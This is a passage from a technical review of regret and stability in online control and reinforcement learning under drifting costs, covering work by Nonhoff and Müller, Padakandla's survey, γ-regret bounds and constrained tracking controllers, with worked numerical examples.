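Nonhoff and Müller (2022), in *On the relation between dynamic regret and closed-loop stability*, study a different kind of drift, in which the cost function L_t changes and the controller learns it only after acting. The dynamics are fixed and noise-free but may be nonlinear. Each cost has an optimal steady state, consisting of a state θ_t and the input η_t that holds the system there. The benchmark is at this steady state at every step, even if no controller could move between steady states that quickly.

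They say that an algorithm has bounded dynamic regret if

R_T ≤ C_η·Σ‖η_t − η_{t−1}‖ + C_θ·Σ‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖ + C

for every permitted sequence of costs, with constants that do not depend on T. The bound is a fixed number only if the steady state stops moving. If it moves by the same distance at every step, "bounded" regret can grow linearly for ever.

Their first theorem has four assumptions:

- Each cost is zero at its optimal steady state and positive elsewhere. It is at least some increasing function of the distance from that steady state, and this function is the same for all costs.
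- The algorithm's input depends only on the current state, a memory of fixed size and the latest cost function it has seen.
- For a constant cost, C is at most an increasing function of the distance between the starting point and the set where the system and the memory keep the optimal steady state. The starting point includes both the state and the memory, and the function is zero at zero distance.
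- For a constant cost, the total regret of an endless run is at least another such function of the same distance.

Under these assumptions, bounded dynamic regret for changing costs implies that the system is stable when the cost is constant. It stays near the optimum if it starts near it, and it converges to the optimum from any starting point.

The proof uses V, the total regret from the current step onward, as a Lyapunov function. If the cost function does not change over time, the steady state does not move, so V is finite. Each step lowers V by the excess cost incurred in that step, so V never rises, and it goes to zero because it is the remainder of a convergent series. By the fourth assumption, the distance from the optimum must then go to zero too. The third assumption ensures that V is small when the system starts near the optimum, which keeps the system near it.

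In the scalar regulator without noise, with *a* = 1 and the optimal gain, V is 1.618x². A step from x = 1 has a cost of 1.382 and reduces the deviation to 0.382. V falls from 1.618 to 0.236, a drop exactly equal to the cost of the step.

The conclusion covers only periods of constant cost. During drift, the theorem limits the state no more than the regret bound already does.

### When stability implies bounded dynamic regret

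Stability alone does not limit regret because convergence can be too slow. Nonhoff and Müller give an example in which the distance from the optimum after t steps is 1/t of the starting distance. The system converges, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the cost is at least the distance and the starting distance is 1, regret is at least about 15 after a million steps and keeps growing. When they change the algorithm so that the distance falls as 1/t², the sum of the distances never exceeds 2.65. If the cost were the squared distance, even the original algorithm would have finite regret.

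Their second theorem keeps the assumption about the cost functions and adds four more:

- The number of cost changes in any interval is less than N₀ plus the interval's length divided by φ, where φ must be large enough.
- For every constant cost, ‖x_t − θ‖ ≤ k·‖x_0 − θ‖·σ(t), with the same k and σ for all costs. The function σ starts at 1, never rises and goes to zero.
- The input's distance from the last known optimal input is at most a fraction, below 1, of its previous distance, plus fixed multiples of the state's distance from the last known optimal state and of that steady state's latest movement.
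- A change in the state or input changes any cost by at most a fixed multiple of its size.

If the values of σ(t) have a finite sum, the algorithm has bounded dynamic regret. Each change in the cost restarts the convergence, and the resulting errors add up to at most a fixed multiple of the distance the steady state moved. Suppose k = 1, σ(t) = 0.9^t, and the optimal state jumps by 0.1 every 100 steps. Information about each jump reaches the controller one step late, which adds an error of 0.1, and the errors during the convergence that follows add up to at most about 1. After a million steps, the total is at most about 11,000.

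The first of these conditions excludes steady drift. If k = 2 and σ(t) = 0.9^t, the distance from the optimum may double after a change and take seven steps to fall below its starting value. With changes at every step, it could keep doubling. Nonhoff and Müller suspect that the condition is unnecessary if a small movement of the steady state raises the error bound only slightly. The recursion for e(t) above has this property, and its target may move at every step.

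Some controllers have a regret bound of this form. *Data-driven online convex optimization for control of dynamical systems* (2021) presents one that uses previously recorded data and two gradient evaluations per step, and bounds its regret by a multiple of the steady state's total movement. But neither this bound nor the two theorems cover drifting dynamics, which remain the harder case.

### Padakandla's division of the field

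Padakandla divides methods for changing environments into regret methods, which usually estimate a model and work over a finite horizon, and infinite-horizon methods, which usually aim for a policy that controls the system well. She objects that regret methods minimise losses only during learning, and that there are "no known theoretical results to obtain a policy" from the minimised regret.

Her own survey contains exceptions, such as Q-FPL, a regret method it lists among the infinite-horizon and model-free approaches. Q-FPL divides time into intervals and learns a new table of action values in each one. It stores these tables and uses them to choose actions in the next interval, after adding random perturbations, a strategy known as Follow the Perturbed Leader. Its regret is the average reward per step of the best fixed policy minus its own average. The survey's formula averages over T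 steps, although the process has no end. Because the benchmark is a fixed policy, low regret does not show that Q-FPL stays close to a moving optimum.

Padakandla lists UCRL2 as a finite-horizon method, but its regret is measured against T times the optimal average reward of an infinite-horizon process. T is only the number of steps over which regret is summed.

The distinction between model-based and model-free methods is also loose. The survey defines a model-based method as one that estimates transition probabilities and rewards, yet it calls RLCD model-free even though RLCD estimates both. It also lists RATS as model-free, although RATS needs a correct snapshot of the process at every decision. RestartQ-UCB, by contrast, has a dynamic regret bound without estimating a model.

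Later work on fixed environments makes the division harder to maintain. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, study two forms of regret for processes that never reset. One compares the learner's rewards with the optimal long-run average. The other, γ-regret, adds up

(1−γ)·V*(s_t) − r_t,

where γ is the discount factor, V* is the optimal discounted value, s_t is the state the learner has reached and r_t is its reward. They mention two model-free methods with bounds on γ-regret, Double Q-learning and Q-SlowSwitch-Adv.

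γ-regret can be sublinear even if some mistakes are irreversible, but only because it ignores their later consequences. If a machine breaks permanently and earns nothing from then on, both V* and the reward are zero, so the regret stops growing. An operator would hardly call this success.

Zamir and colleagues also greatly shorten the run needed before the average-reward bound reaches the best possible rate. With ten states, four actions and a difference of at most 10 in total reward between starting states, the previous practical algorithm with the optimal rate needed about 10^62 steps, while the new one needs about 40,000 if it is given the limit of 10 in advance. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. However, the new algorithm assumes fixed parameters, and in the average-reward case it sets its discount factor to 1 − 1/T, so the run length T must still be set in advance.

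Control engineers have also combined regret with an infinite horizon. In *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon*, Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2023) repeatedly compute a policy with low regret over a limited horizon, carry out its first steps and plan again. They prove stability and bounded regret relative to a controller that knows all future disturbances. Regret can again grow linearly despite this bound, because the definition of bounded regret first subtracts γ² times the sum of the squared disturbances, where γ is now a performance level rather than a discount factor. If γ = 0.5 and every disturbance has size 1, the subtracted amount grows by 0.25 per step. The system itself must be known and fixed.

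Padakandla's objection about policies is too strong for fixed environments. If a learner has a total regret of 1,000 over a million episodes, picking one of its policies at random gives an expected loss of 0.001 per episode. The objection is sound under drift, because a randomly chosen old policy may be outdated and the latest one may come from a period when the learner was performing badly. Whether a guarantee limits a sum or the error at each time therefore matters more than the horizon or the use of a model.

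### Which objective suits which application

Regret suits tasks that end soon, where learning takes up much of the run. Padakandla describes a pricing program that has to sell a fixed stock by a certain date while demand changes in unknown ways. Suppose a learner loses 1 per customer for the first 200 customers and 0.01 for each of the next 800. The first 200 customers account for 96% of the total loss, and a regret bound includes them, while the long-run loss of 0.01 per customer leaves them out. Regret also suits choosing promotions for an online shop, where a bad spell does limited damage because the loss per visitor is bounded.

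If the same learner runs for a hundred million steps, the first 200 account for 0.02% of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on the steady loss. This favours tracking for traffic signals and communication networks, which have no natural end date. Soilse, a traffic-signal controller in Padakandla's survey, changes its learning rate and exploration when it detects a significant change in traffic density. The survey also describes a cellular-network scheduler that handles changing channels and whose objective is an average over an endless run.

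Regret relative to a changing benchmark can still be useful in a long-running plant when the disturbances are hard to predict. Martin and colleagues cite applications of controllers designed to minimize this regret to a helicopter's forward motion and to wind energy conversion. In these applications, the controllers performed nearly as well as whichever standard design suited the disturbances, either the one for random noise or the one for the worst case. They also note that the controllers had no proven guarantee of safety.

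A helicopter or a robot needs limits that hold at every step, and a low average or total doesn't guarantee them. Nonhoff, Al Torshan and Müller, in *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization*, add such limits to a tracking method for costs that change unpredictably, for instance with energy prices. At each step, the controller takes one gradient step towards the steady state that was optimal for the latest known cost. A reference governor then moves the system's reference only as far in that direction as the constraints allow under every permitted disturbance. Nonhoff and colleagues prove that the system never violates its constraints, and that its dynamic regret is at most proportional to the changes in the costs and the size of the disturbances. They tested the method on a simulated mobile robot. The proof assumes that the matrices A and B, which describe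 the system's dynamics, are known and constant, so a robot whose own dynamics drift would need a different proof.
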